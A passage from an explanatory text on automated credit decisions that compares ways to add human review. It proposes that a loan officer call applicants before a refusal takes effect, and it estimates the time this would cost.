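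| It drew the wrong conclusion from correct data in an ordinary case | No | Rarely | No | Only if she supplies useful new facts | Perhaps, if the critic predicts better |
| **Is a human meaningfully involved in every decision?** | Yes, if he can also decide the loan | Yes | No | No | Yes, if he checks the file himself |

Only the customer can point out the namesake's payments, and when review happens on request, she can do so only after a refusal. Before the bank refused anyone, an officer could instead call the customer, tell her which facts counted against her and ask whether they were correct. He could then check her answer and decide with the new information, so a human would be involved in every refusal before it took effect.

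If the system recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 applicants and each call takes ten minutes, the calls would take an officer about 33 hours, plus the time needed to check the answers. Most calls would probably not change the decision. The approvals would still be automated unless someone reviewed them too, so in the EU the bank would need a legal ground for them.
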